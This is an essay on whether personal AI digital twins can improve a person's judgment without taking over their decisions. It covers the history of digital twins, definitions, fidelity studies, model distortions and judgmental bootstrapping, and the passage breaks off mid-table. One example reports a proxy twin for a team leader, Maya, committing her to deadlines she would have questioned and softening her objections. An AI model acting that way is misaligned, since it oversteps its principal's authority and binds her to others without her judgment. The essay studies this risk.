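# Personal digital twins as advisers: can AI improve a person's judgment without taking over their decisions?

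## What is a personal digital twin, and how does advising differ from deciding?

A personal digital twin is an AI model of one particular person, built from that person's data and used to predict what they would think or choose, to advise them, or to act for them. That person is called the twin's principal. The data can be messages, diaries, calendars, recordings or a history of past decisions. The word "twin" comes from engineering and does not imply that the likeness is accurate. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the word is misleading when applied to people.

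Suppose Ana has a week to answer an offer of a job in another city, and she has a digital twin trained on her messages, diary and past choices. The twin could predict her answer, help her think the offer through, or write to the employer and accept. The same model might be able to do all three, but only the third would make the decision for her.

A system like hers combines two older ideas. One is the engineer's digital twin, a model of a machine kept up to date with sensor data. The other is intelligence amplification, a programme from the early years of computing that aimed to help people think better while still doing the thinking themselves.

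### A model kept in step with a machine

The engineer Michael Grieves presented the first version of the digital twin, then unnamed, at a manufacturing forum in October 2002. Grieves (2019) recounts in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* that it became the Mirrored Spaces Model, then the Information Mirroring Model, and finally the digital twin, a name that John Vickers of NASA had coined.

In a digital twin of an aircraft engine, sensors measure fuel flow, temperature and blade speed, and software uses the readings to update a computer model of that particular engine. The model then forecasts, for example, when a part will fail, and a person or control system changes the real engine in response. The sensors take new readings from the changed engine, and the cycle repeats. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) makes this two-way exchange central to its definition,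 so a simulation that receives no data from the machine it models is not a digital twin, however detailed it is.

Grieves adds that, besides the general design of a product, there can be a separate twin for each item that leaves the factory, but only where someone needs to follow that item through its life, as with an aeroplane but not a paper clip. This point also applies to people. He also considers correlation sufficient, because an engineer can head off a failure by knowing which readings tend to come before it, without knowing why. That is sensible for a turbine, but it would be of little help to Ana, who presumably wants reasons.

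The National Academies describe systems in which the twin controls the machine automatically, systems in which a human decides with the twin's support, and systems in which the two share the work. Engineers therefore distinguished advising from deciding well before anyone modelled a mind. But they were modelling a turbine, and somebody else made the decisions, whereas Ana is both the person modelled and the person who decides. She may well choose differently after reading her twin's forecast, while an engineer's reading of a turbine's forecast does not itself change how the turbine wears.

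The idea of a digital twin spread from machines to people through medicine and office administration. *Digital Twins*, an e-book by de Kerckhove, Henz and Saracco for the engineering body IEEE, describes early personal twins that held physiological data and travel histories, and counts even the pandemic "green pass" as a minimal one. Twins of what a person knows grew out of companies' records of their employees' skills. An IEEE initiative mapped personal knowledge onto a scheme of about 14,000 items, and Takao Nakamura of the Japanese telecoms company NTT proposed adding personality and ways of thinking. Large language models later made it possible to produce text in a given person's manner. According to Annoni and colleagues, researchers and start-ups then adopted the engineers' word "twin" for these models.

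### Strengthening the thinker

The second idea is older. In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did in the hours he regarded as work. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours putting the figures into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. Worse, he found that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

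He therefore proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and do the evaluating, while computers do the routine work that prepares a decision. Computers would also have a limited advisory role, making elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action where statistics made this possible. He contrasted this scheme with the big automated control systems of the day, in which human operators were left with whatever the designers had failed to automate.

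Licklider did not think the arrangement would last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions eventually, and estimated that the interim would last 15 years, or perhaps "10 or 500". People would set the goals "at least in the early years". This is a problem for anyone who wants to use his scheme today, because if humans keep the goals and the criteria only because machines are bad at them, the case for human control weakens as machines improve. Ana's claim to the final say does not depend on how well a machine forecasts, because she is the one who would move to the other city.

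Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and find solutions. He thought a lack of native intelligence rarely held people back. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and working methods.

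Engelbart describes an architect working at a screen with a computer called the "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside. The clerk redraws the view, looks up catalogue data, and computes that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect still decides what to do about the window, but now knows about an effect of the design that was hard to see before.

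Engelbart's clerk helped an architect by working with a model of the building. A personal digital twin models the user, in this case the architect, so its output concerns what that person wants, fears and tends to do.

### What counts as a twin of a mind

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful current definition. In it, a cognitive digital twin is a computer model of one particular person's mind, covering what they currently think or feel, how they are inclined to respond, or how they reason. New data about the person's behaviour, body or circumstances keeps the model up to date. The twin's purpose is to model, predict or simulate that person's thinking, or to act as their proxy in communication or decisions.

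The definition has four parts. The model is person-specific, meaning it is meant to represent Ana rather than the average professional her age. It is dynamic, so a diary entry from last night can change it. It is cognitive, meaning it models things like beliefs, goals, emotions, judgment or communication style (a twin of Ana's heart would be a different kind of human digital twin). And it has operational consequences, meaning somebody uses the output to simulate, classify, intervene, delegate or act. A model can meet this definition without being conscious or being Ana in any sense.

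Bonagiri and colleagues do not count a model as a full twin if it is built once from a fixed archive and does not update, or if it draws on more than one person, like the model of "workers like Maya" in one of their examples. They still want such models to face the same scrutiny once someone applies the output as though it revealed a particular person's mind. The phrase "personal digital twin" is a little looser than their term, and it includes a model built from a fixed archive as long as the archive is the person's own.

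Several familiar products come close to the definition without meeting it:

- A recommender on a jobs site ranks adverts by what Ana is likely to click. It models her behaviour in one domain and has no use for her reasons.
- A chatbot with memory might store the fact that she hates long commutes. It moves towards being a twin as it builds up a lasting picture of her beliefs, moods and way of deciding, and as its answers begin to shape her choices or her idea of herself.
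- An ordinary task agent can book her train to the interview from an instruction and a credit card number. It becomes a twin when it acts on a model of what she would want, or writes to people as her.

Whether a system advises or decides depends on what it does, not on what its maker calls it. An update can therefore move a product from advising to deciding, and the user may not notice.

### Predicting, advising, acting

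When the twin predicts, it makes a claim about what Ana will do, such as that she will probably accept the job, or that she will turn it down if the salary stays the same. The test of a prediction is fidelity, which is how closely the twin's answers match the ones Ana would give herself. A prediction that she will take the job is not yet advice, because it doesn't show that she should take it, and her record may be full of choices she regrets.

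The prediction can also go to someone other than Ana. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a patient, Diego, whose clinic runs a model of him before changing his treatment, to predict whether involving his family would help him keep taking his medication or would break his trust. Diego never interacts with the system. If he objects that involving his family would do harm and the model predicts otherwise, his therapist has to decide whether to rely on Diego's judgment or the model's prediction. Ana's prospective employer might also want a model of her, to find the lowest salary she would accept. A model that someone builds without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent is called a shadow twin.

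A twin that works as an adviser sends its output only to its principal, who then decides. Ana's twin might bring up the diary entries from her last move, when she was lonely for most of a year. It might point out that she has asked the employer about pay but never about hours, or compare the offer with what she wrote in January about wanting more time for her friends. It might also recommend an answer outright, but Ana would still have to act on it before anything happened.

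A proxy speaks or acts towards others in the principal's name. As Ana's proxy, the twin writes to the employer, asks for a later start date, and may bargain over salary or accept the offer. Bonagiri and colleagues give a second example, the team leader Maya, whose twin answers her mail and attends minor meetings. Clients like the quick replies, but the twin also commits Maya to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have put bluntly. Others now rely on those commitments, so she cannot simply ignore them as she could ignore bad advice.

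The same authors measure a proxy's power by its authority and its autonomy. Authority is what the twin may do. With little authority it can only suggest, with more it can carry out bounded tasks such as booking an appointment, and with the most it can spend money, disclose information or commit its principal. Autonomy is whether it waits for a request or starts things by itself. A twin with much autonomy but little authority will keep interrupting Ana with suggestions, while one with much authority but little autonomy does nothing until she asks and can then do a great deal. As a remedy, they propose delegation in the strict sense, a grant of power to decide or act within stated limits, which the principal can inspect and withdraw. For example, Ana could let the twin settle the start date but bar it from accepting the job.

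An adviser can have a great deal of influence without any authority, so advice may not always be the safe end of this scale. In Diego's case, the clinic's model has no power to act, but it may still steer his care because the clinicians act on its predictions.

### Better judgment, and the final say

Whether such a twin can improve Ana's judgment depends first on what counts as better judgment. Her judgment could be better by her own standards, meaning that she considers the things she cares about, gives them the weight she thinks they deserve, and would stand by her reasoning later. Annoni and colleagues describe one proposal of this kind, iSAGE, a "digital ethical twin" that would help people make moral decisions from their own evolving values and beliefs. Her judgment could also be better in its outcomes, meaning that a year later she is happier or more secure than she would otherwise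 have been.

Good judgment and good outcomes don't always go together. If the new firm goes bankrupt in the spring, Ana may still have judged well. If the twin accepts the job without asking her and the job turns out splendidly, she has benefited without exercising any judgment. Outcomes still count as evidence, since someone who wants security above all and keeps joining firms that fold is probably judging badly even by their own standards. But the outcome alone cannot show that a person's judgment has improved, so augmentation here means help that leaves the principal still making the judgments, and making them better by their own standards.

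Ana's "own standards" may change. Her diary records what mattered to her when she wrote it, but people sometimes move to another city because they want to care about different things. If Ana is moving for that reason, a twin that holds her to last year's values would be basing its advice on values she is trying to leave behind. She has to be able to correct the twin's account of what she values.

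The other half of the question is sovereign authority, which is a person's final say over their own decisions, including the power to overrule, narrow or end any delegation. Ana can hand the decision about her start date to a proxy and keep this authority, as long as she can take the decision back. But she could have the right to decide while someone or something else effectively controls the outcome, so an "approve" button is weak evidence that she is in control.

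The central question is whether a twin can improve Ana's judgment by her own standards while she keeps the final say over her decisions. These goals are in tension because a twin worth consulting will sometimes be right when she is wrong, and the more often she sees that happen, the less reason she has to overrule the twin.

The difference between advising and deciding has become a practical matter because personal agents are now widely used. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent Muse in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Muse books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, 2026). Meta also promises that it "suggests ideas" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026), so the same product is both adviser and proxy. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to subscribers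 paying $20 a month. Dots can send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026), and those accounts also hold much of what a twin of that user would need.

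## How is a twin built, and how well does it predict its person?

Most personal digital twins combine a general-purpose language model with material about one person. The builder chooses what to collect and how to give it to the model, and every method loses some information. To measure fidelity, researchers ask the person and the twin the same questions and compare the answers. One well-known test reports a score of 85 per cent, while another reports an average correlation of 0.20. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers score the answers and how closely the test questions resemble the material the twin already has.

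### From a person's records to a model

The material for a twin can come from an interview. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked 99 scripted questions written by researchers outside the team, starting with the person's life story, and about 82 follow-up questions of its own. In an interview, people can bring up things that no questionnaire designer would have thought to ask about. But the transcripts contained the answers to only about one in ten of the survey questions that Park and colleagues later used as a test, and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

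Researchers can compare questionnaire answers from person to person, but a questionnaire covers only what its designers asked. The main public collection is Twin-2K-500, in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their background, personality, economic preferences and reasoning. Park and colleagues found that interviews worked better for predicting facts about background and work, questionnaires worked better for predicting attitudes, and using both worked best.

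Ana's twin has neither. The records it uses took her no extra effort and date from when things happened. However, she wrote the messages for other people, and perhaps wrote in the diary mostly when she was unhappy. Annoni and colleagues add that text leaves out tone of voice, gestures and unspoken thoughts, and that people who know they are being recorded tend to present an edited version of themselves.

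The simplest way to use such material is to put all of it into the model's context, the text a model processes before it answers. For a Twin-2K-500 twin, this means about 128,000 characters of questions and answers, followed by a new question and an instruction to answer as that person. This requires no training, and Ana could correct a mistake by editing the text. But the underlying model stays the same, so where the profile has a gap, the answer will reflect what people in general, or people like Ana, would say.

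Ana's diary may be too long to give to the model in full. With retrieval, a search step picks out the passages that look relevant to a question and gives the model only those. This ties the answer to particular records that Ana can look up. The search fails when a passage's relevance is not obvious. For example, a search for "job offer" could easily miss the entry about how much Sunday dinners with her sister helped her through a bad winter.

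Another method is to keep running notes and discard the detail, as Park and colleagues' interviewer did during the interview. This can turn a single remark into a trait. When a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the notes would describe the participant as "outdoorsy", potentially spending a lot of time outdoors. Such losses seem small on average, since reducing whole interviews to bullet points lowered accuracy on the test survey only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. However, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, because a summary did worse than the full set of answers in an earlier test on Twin-2K-500.

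Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the person's own writing. According to Annoni and colleagues, this is how a model picks up someone's tone, style and preferences. It is also the hardest method to correct, since Ana can delete a diary entry but cannot easily remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The model also needs retraining to keep up with changes in her life and views.

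Researchers also fine-tune a model on data from many people at once, which teaches it how interviews and earlier answers relate to later ones. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and its accuracy on people it had not trained on rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent. But the training data included hundreds of other participants' answers to the test questions, and no such data exists for a personal decision like whether Ana should take the job.

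More material improves a twin's accuracy only slightly. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) treats it as an open question which kinds of personal history are useful for prediction at all.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

The broadest test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mainly at Columbia University. The team invited the people behind Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new studies, on topics including hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and job choices. Of those invited, 1,784 took part, many in more than one study. The team pre-registered 164 outcomes, fixing in advance what it would measure. Each twin ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with its person's earlier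 answers in context, and answered the same questions as that person.

Peng and colleagues used two main measures. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Correlation measures, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

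| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and adding the person's 500 answers raised this only to 0.748. So nearly nine tenths of the improvement over chance came from the model's general picture of how people answer. The difference between the full twin and one with only demographic facts was not statistically significant.

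The full twins had clearly higher correlations, but 0.197 is still weak. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people on a typical question. The correlations were higher for questions about personality, conflict and how people deal with technology, and lower for politics and topics on which people want to look good.

### How a twin can be accurate and know little

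The two measures can give different results. Suppose Ana and four other people rate their willingness to move to another city for work from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). One model predicts 4 for everyone. Another has a twin for each person, and these twins overestimate willingness to move but rank the five people almost correctly.

| | Own answer | Same answer for everyone | Individual twins |
|---|---|---|---|
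| Ana | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Chloe | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| David | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Elif | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average distance | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 0.97 |

The scale is six steps long, so both methods have an accuracy of 1 − 1.2/6, or 0.80. Random guessing would average about 0.67 here. But the model that always answers 4 gives no information about who wants to move. Its correlation is undefined because its answers never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. The individual twins don't predict anyone's answer exactly, but an employer could use them to rank the five people almost perfectly.

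The pattern was similar in the real data. On one question about feeling a lack of control, using the full twins instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Neither number is quite what Ana needs. She does not want to know how she ranks against Ben, and a good average doesn't help her if she is one of the people the model gets wrong. In the example, the constant answer is exactly right for Chloe, who is average, but two steps off for Ana.

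A better model might predict more accurately from the same answers, but perhaps not by much. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model separately for each question, using the full profiles of up to 650 participants and their actual answers to that question. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that even 500 well-chosen questions leave out most of what determines a person's answer to a new one. The twins' correlation was about the same as the statistical model's when it was trained on some 180 participants, a good result given that the twins had no one's answers to the question.

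### Why an earlier study reported 85 per cent

The 85 per cent figure comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study, in 2024. Because people don't answer consistently, the team asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a person repeated 80 per cent of their answers and the twin matched 68 per cent, the twin would score 85 per cent.

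In late 2026 Park and colleagues reran the study on Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released that year. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were as follows:

- Random guessing matched 35 per cent of people's answers, and always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3 per cent.
- Twins with only demographic facts matched 60.4 per cent.
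- Twins with the interview matched 69.4 per cent, and those with the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent.
- The participants themselves, two weeks later, matched 79.5 per cent.

Dividing by 79.5 turns the interview twins' 69.4 per cent into 87 per cent, but it also turns the demographic twins' 60.4 per cent into 76 per cent. The interview therefore adds nine points of raw accuracy, which is much more than anything Peng and colleagues found but less than a reader might expect from "85 per cent". The original report on Twin-2K-500 could mislead in the same way, because it gave an accuracy of 72 per cent, or 88 per cent relative to people's own consistency, with no demographic twins for comparison.

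The twins are also far more consistent than the people they model. When Park and colleagues ran the twins twice, the twins repeated 95 per cent of their survey answers. If Ana wavers about the job, her twin's steady answer may look like a settled preference that she does not have.

The two teams also calculate correlation differently. Park and colleagues' headline figures compare answers within one person, and a twin can fairly easily predict that someone will score higher on one trait than another if most people do. For the Big Five personality traits, their interview twins had a correlation of 0.83 within persons and 0.56 across persons. For choices in economic games with real money at stake, the figures were 0.48 and 0.11.

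Even 0.56 is well above Peng and colleagues' average, so the arithmetic explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the questions. Park and colleagues tested their twins mostly on attitudes and traits, and the interviews covered many of the same topics. The team removed questions that repeated the interview, but twins with survey data could still draw on neighbouring questions from the same survey. In an earlier analysis of 100 participants with GPT-4o, removing the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64 to 60 per cent. Peng and colleagues tested their twins in new studies with new material. In the economic games, where the interviews provided little relevant information, Park and colleagues' twins did worse than the average in the Columbia studies.

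Three of Park's team, including Park, also have a commercial interest. They co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, after collecting the data but before making the revisions. The interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot fully check how much they reveal. I would trust the lower figures more for Ana, because she faces a real choice in a situation that is new to her.

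A test called HugAgent points the same way. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing, then asked models to predict both their current views and their answers to new hypothetical cases. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the best model got 77.6 per cent of current views right but only 68.6 per cent of answers in new situations, while the participants matched their own earlier answers 85.7 per cent of the time. Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions for the new cases. On the healthcare questions, when GPT-4o predicted that a person would change their mind, it usually got the direction right, but it was right only 49 per cent of the time about whether a person would change at all. Ana's twin might likewise predict correctly that more money would draw her towards the job, but not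 how much would be enough.

Twins made from everyday writing have done worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models by giving them people's Facebook posts and having them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models did not consistently predict people's answers better with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the errors. The predictions were best for people near the middle of each trait and often wrong for those at the extremes. This is the closest test to Ana's case, but it used public posts rather than a diary, and the models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) are old.

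### Newer models and the five distortions

Changing the model made little difference in the Columbia studies. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour. GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero did best overall, but it raised the correlation only to 0.232.

Park and colleagues' tests of 2026 models show slow progress. With the same interviews and prompt, and a subset of 50 participants, accuracy rose five points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, reaching 70 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 70 per cent. The participants' own consistency was 80 per cent.

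Peng and colleagues also found five systematic distortions in their twins' answers. Park and colleagues looked for versions of all five with Opus 5.5 and found that some were much smaller.

Insufficient individuation means that twins differ from each other less than people do. In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of the generic model, which had no personal data, than to its own principal's. The average distances were 0.175 and 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Opus 5.5 and both interview and survey data, the twins were closer to their principals, agreeing with them on 73 per cent of answers and with the generic model on 64 per cent.

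Peng and colleagues also found stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer, at 0.132, to the answers of twins given only demographic facts. A twin like this might predict that Ana will stay near her family because many women her age would, whatever she wrote in her diary. In Park and colleagues' retest, the twins agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

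Representation bias means twins are more accurate for some groups than others. In the Columbia studies, they were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found that richer data narrowed the gaps by education and income to under three points, but the gap by religious attendance grew. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins in a Pew Research Center test were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

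The Columbia twins' ideological biases extended beyond left and right. Their answers showed more trust in other people than their principals' answers did, and a more favourable view of technology. For instance, they were more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If Ana's new employer monitors its staff with software, her twin might underestimate how much she would mind. Park and colleagues checked only for a liberal or conservative lean and found almost none, so their twins may still be biased towards technology.

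The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly answered factual questions that the people they modeled got wrong, and they failed to reproduce some well-known human biases in new experiments. They did show the bias in a classic experiment on default options, probably because the model's training data included the published result. Opus 5.5 did no better. Its choices in the economic games were as far from people's when it had interviews and surveys as when it had only demographic facts. Fine-tuning replaced one error with another, since the trained model contributed more generously than people did. Ana's twin would therefore probably predict a more sensible decision than she would make, which makes its forecast less accurate but might not make its advice worse.

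### Is "twin" the wrong word?

Annoni and colleagues think these systems should not be called twins. They argue that because twins are two separate people, the word can imply no more than strong similarity, and they give three interpretations of what has to be similar.

On the behaviourist reading, only the twin's output matters. People who know Ana should be unable to tell its messages from hers, though it does not have to predict her exact words. On the representational reading, the twin must also have access to the facts, memories and experiences that shaped her, and show one consistent character at work, at home and with friends. Annoni and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's writings. It might produce new arguments in his style, but it would not represent him because it would lack his love of photography and his personal relationships.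 On the phenomenal reading, the twin must also have conscious experiences like Ana's.

They conclude that current systems fail on all three. They think language models are almost certainly not conscious. On the representational reading, they argue that data captures a tiny fraction of a life, and that it is hard for models to stay consistent across contexts without carrying private information from one into another.

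Their evidence on the behaviourist reading is an experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Dennett's philosophical writings, then asked him and the model the same ten questions, collecting four unedited answers to each from the model. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely tell Dennett's answers from the model's. This cannot show that a twin built on a 2026 model would fail the same test, because the experiment, published in 2024, covered only one model of one philosopher, and experts on Dennett are unusually demanding judges.

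Annoni and colleagues give other reasons: personal data has gaps, models produce false information, and people change while a trained model stays fixed. The first two apply to every method of construction. The third applies mostly to fine-tuning, because a twin that uses retrieval or running notes can take in what Ana wrote last night without retraining.

Sounding like someone is also different from predicting them. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues measured how closely the twins' responses to questionnaires and tasks matched the participants', but did not test whether anyone who knew the participants could tell twin from person. A twin could write exactly like Ana and still be wrong about the job. This would be worse than an obviously clumsy imitation, because the familiar style would give her a reason to trust a bad prediction.

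Critics of the word "twin" disagree about what is wrong with it. Voinea and colleagues, whom Annoni and colleagues discuss, prefer "AI SIM", short for AI simulated mind, because they think "twin" suggests a closely related but different person and so understates the resemblance. Annoni and colleagues think the word overstates the resemblance, and they find more promise in describing such a system as playing a role, as an actor does.

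An adviser does not need to meet most of these standards. It doesn't need conscious experience, just as a financial adviser doesn't need to share a client's fear of debt to take it into account. It also doesn't have to pass for Ana, because only she will read its output. Behavioural similarity matters much more for a proxy that writes to the employer in her name, because the employer will take its words as hers.

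An adviser does need one part of the representational reading. It needs the facts about Ana that bear on this decision, and its advice has to depend on them. Annoni and colleagues describe this as producing the right output for the right reasons. Suppose the twin predicts that Ana will regret moving. Its reason might be that people of her age and background often do, or that she was lonely for most of a year after her last move. The prediction is the same, but only the second reason is about her, and she can check it against her diary and decide whether it still applies.

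The adviser can do this without a unified model of Ana's character across her whole life, because a twin with no record of her taste in films could still help with the job. Retrieval suits the purpose better than fine-tuning because it can show her the relevant diary entry. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies of people. But they tested predictions rather than advice, so their results don't show whether an accurate model of Ana would tell her anything useful.

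## What can a model of you tell you that you do not already know?

Suppose Ana's twin were a perfect copy of her. If she asked it whether to take the job, it would give the answer she would have given, for the same reasons. If she had forgotten that her rent will go up, the twin would leave that out too. This twin would be an ideal proxy but useless as a second opinion, because an adviser can help her only if it differs from her in a way that improves on her own judgment.

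### Asking the same person twice

Some of the questions behind Ana's decision have correct answers, such as how long her new commute would take. Suppose that she and her twin each estimate it, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors have the same variance, s². Call the correlation between their errors r. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, which simplifies to

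s²(1 + r)/2

If each estimate is typically off by 10 minutes and the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the average of the two is typically off by about 7 minutes. At r = 0.8, it is off by 9.5 minutes. With a perfect copy, r is 1 and the average is off by 10 minutes, which is no better than Ana's own estimate.

Averaging does not correct a mistake that Ana and her twin share. If both leave out a 15-minute walk from the station, their estimates and the average will all tend to be 15 minutes too low, whatever the value of r.

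In three yearly competitions, visitors to a Dutch casino chain guessed how many objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Many guessed more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed the 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018). Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, but averaging even an unlimited number of them would have been barely better than averaging one guess each from two people. Repeated guessing averages out a person's random errors but leaves their personal bias, such as a habit of guessing low. After removing the effects of learning, they estimated that the variance from personal bias was about twice that from random error.

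Consulting a twin built from Ana's own writing is probably more like asking Ana again than asking a second person, but asking again worked better after a delay. A player's two guesses had a correlation above 0.8 when entered at the same time and about 0.5 when entered several weeks apart, and the gain from averaging them rose from 16–18 per cent to about 30 per cent. The players chose when to guess, so the delay may not have caused the improvement, and an earlier replication study found no benefit from waiting. Still, the result suggests a use for an old diary, because a twin that draws on what Ana wrote two years ago may bring in considerations she has since forgotten.

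A twin could also be useful if it resembles its user less closely. The twins in the Columbia studies were closer to the generic language model than to the people they were meant to copy, so their errors might be less correlated with those people's errors. If such a twin is about as accurate as Ana, it gives her a better second opinion than a faithful copy would. But the benefit would come from the general model, and she could get it from an ordinary chatbot without handing over her diary.

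### A model that beats the person it copies

A perfect copy of Ana would reproduce her lapses as well as her principles, but a cruder model might leave the lapses out. Psychologists build such a model through judgmental bootstrapping, in which they fit a simple formula to a person's past judgments and then use the formula in place of the person.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, modelled the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, 861 psychiatric patients seemed from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, that best reproduced the ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Yet 86 per cent of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. The average correlation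 with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 72 per cent of the time.

His explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they judge the same case differently on different days. The formula keeps the judge's policy and drops the random variation. The lens model equation shows when this is enough to win. It treats both the judgment and the truth as weighted sums of the same cues, in this case the 11 scores, plus whatever those sums leave unexplained:

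rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the world, the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues in the way the world requires.
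- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something real that the sums miss, such as a clue that nobody listed.

The formula applies the judge's weights the same way every time and uses only the listed cues, so its validity is G·Rₑ. Suppose G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.7, Rₛ is 0.8 and C is zero. The judge's validity is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. If C rises above about 0.29 and the other values stay the same, the judge does better than the formula. Goldberg's averages (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77, C = 0.08) give validities of 0.29 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, very close to what he measured.

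The example is more favorable than most of the evidence. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings and found an average validity of 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them. The advantage tended to be smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, as Ana must. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn, because people rarely get feedback in real life. Across 52 tasks, the average gain was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero.

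Goldberg also found that the average rating of all 29 psychologists had a validity of 0.35, higher than the typical formula's 0.31. Modelling this average did not improve its validity. Averaging people's ratings cancels their individual biases as well as their random errors. Ana might therefore learn more by asking several friends than by consulting a model of herself, although neither method would correct a misconception that everyone shares.

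### Knowing what to look at

Bootstrapping seems to show that a model can extract a person's wisdom from their inconsistent behaviour. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), put this to a harder test. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared the models of the judges with formulas whose weights they had picked at random, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The figures are correlations with the truth:

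| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
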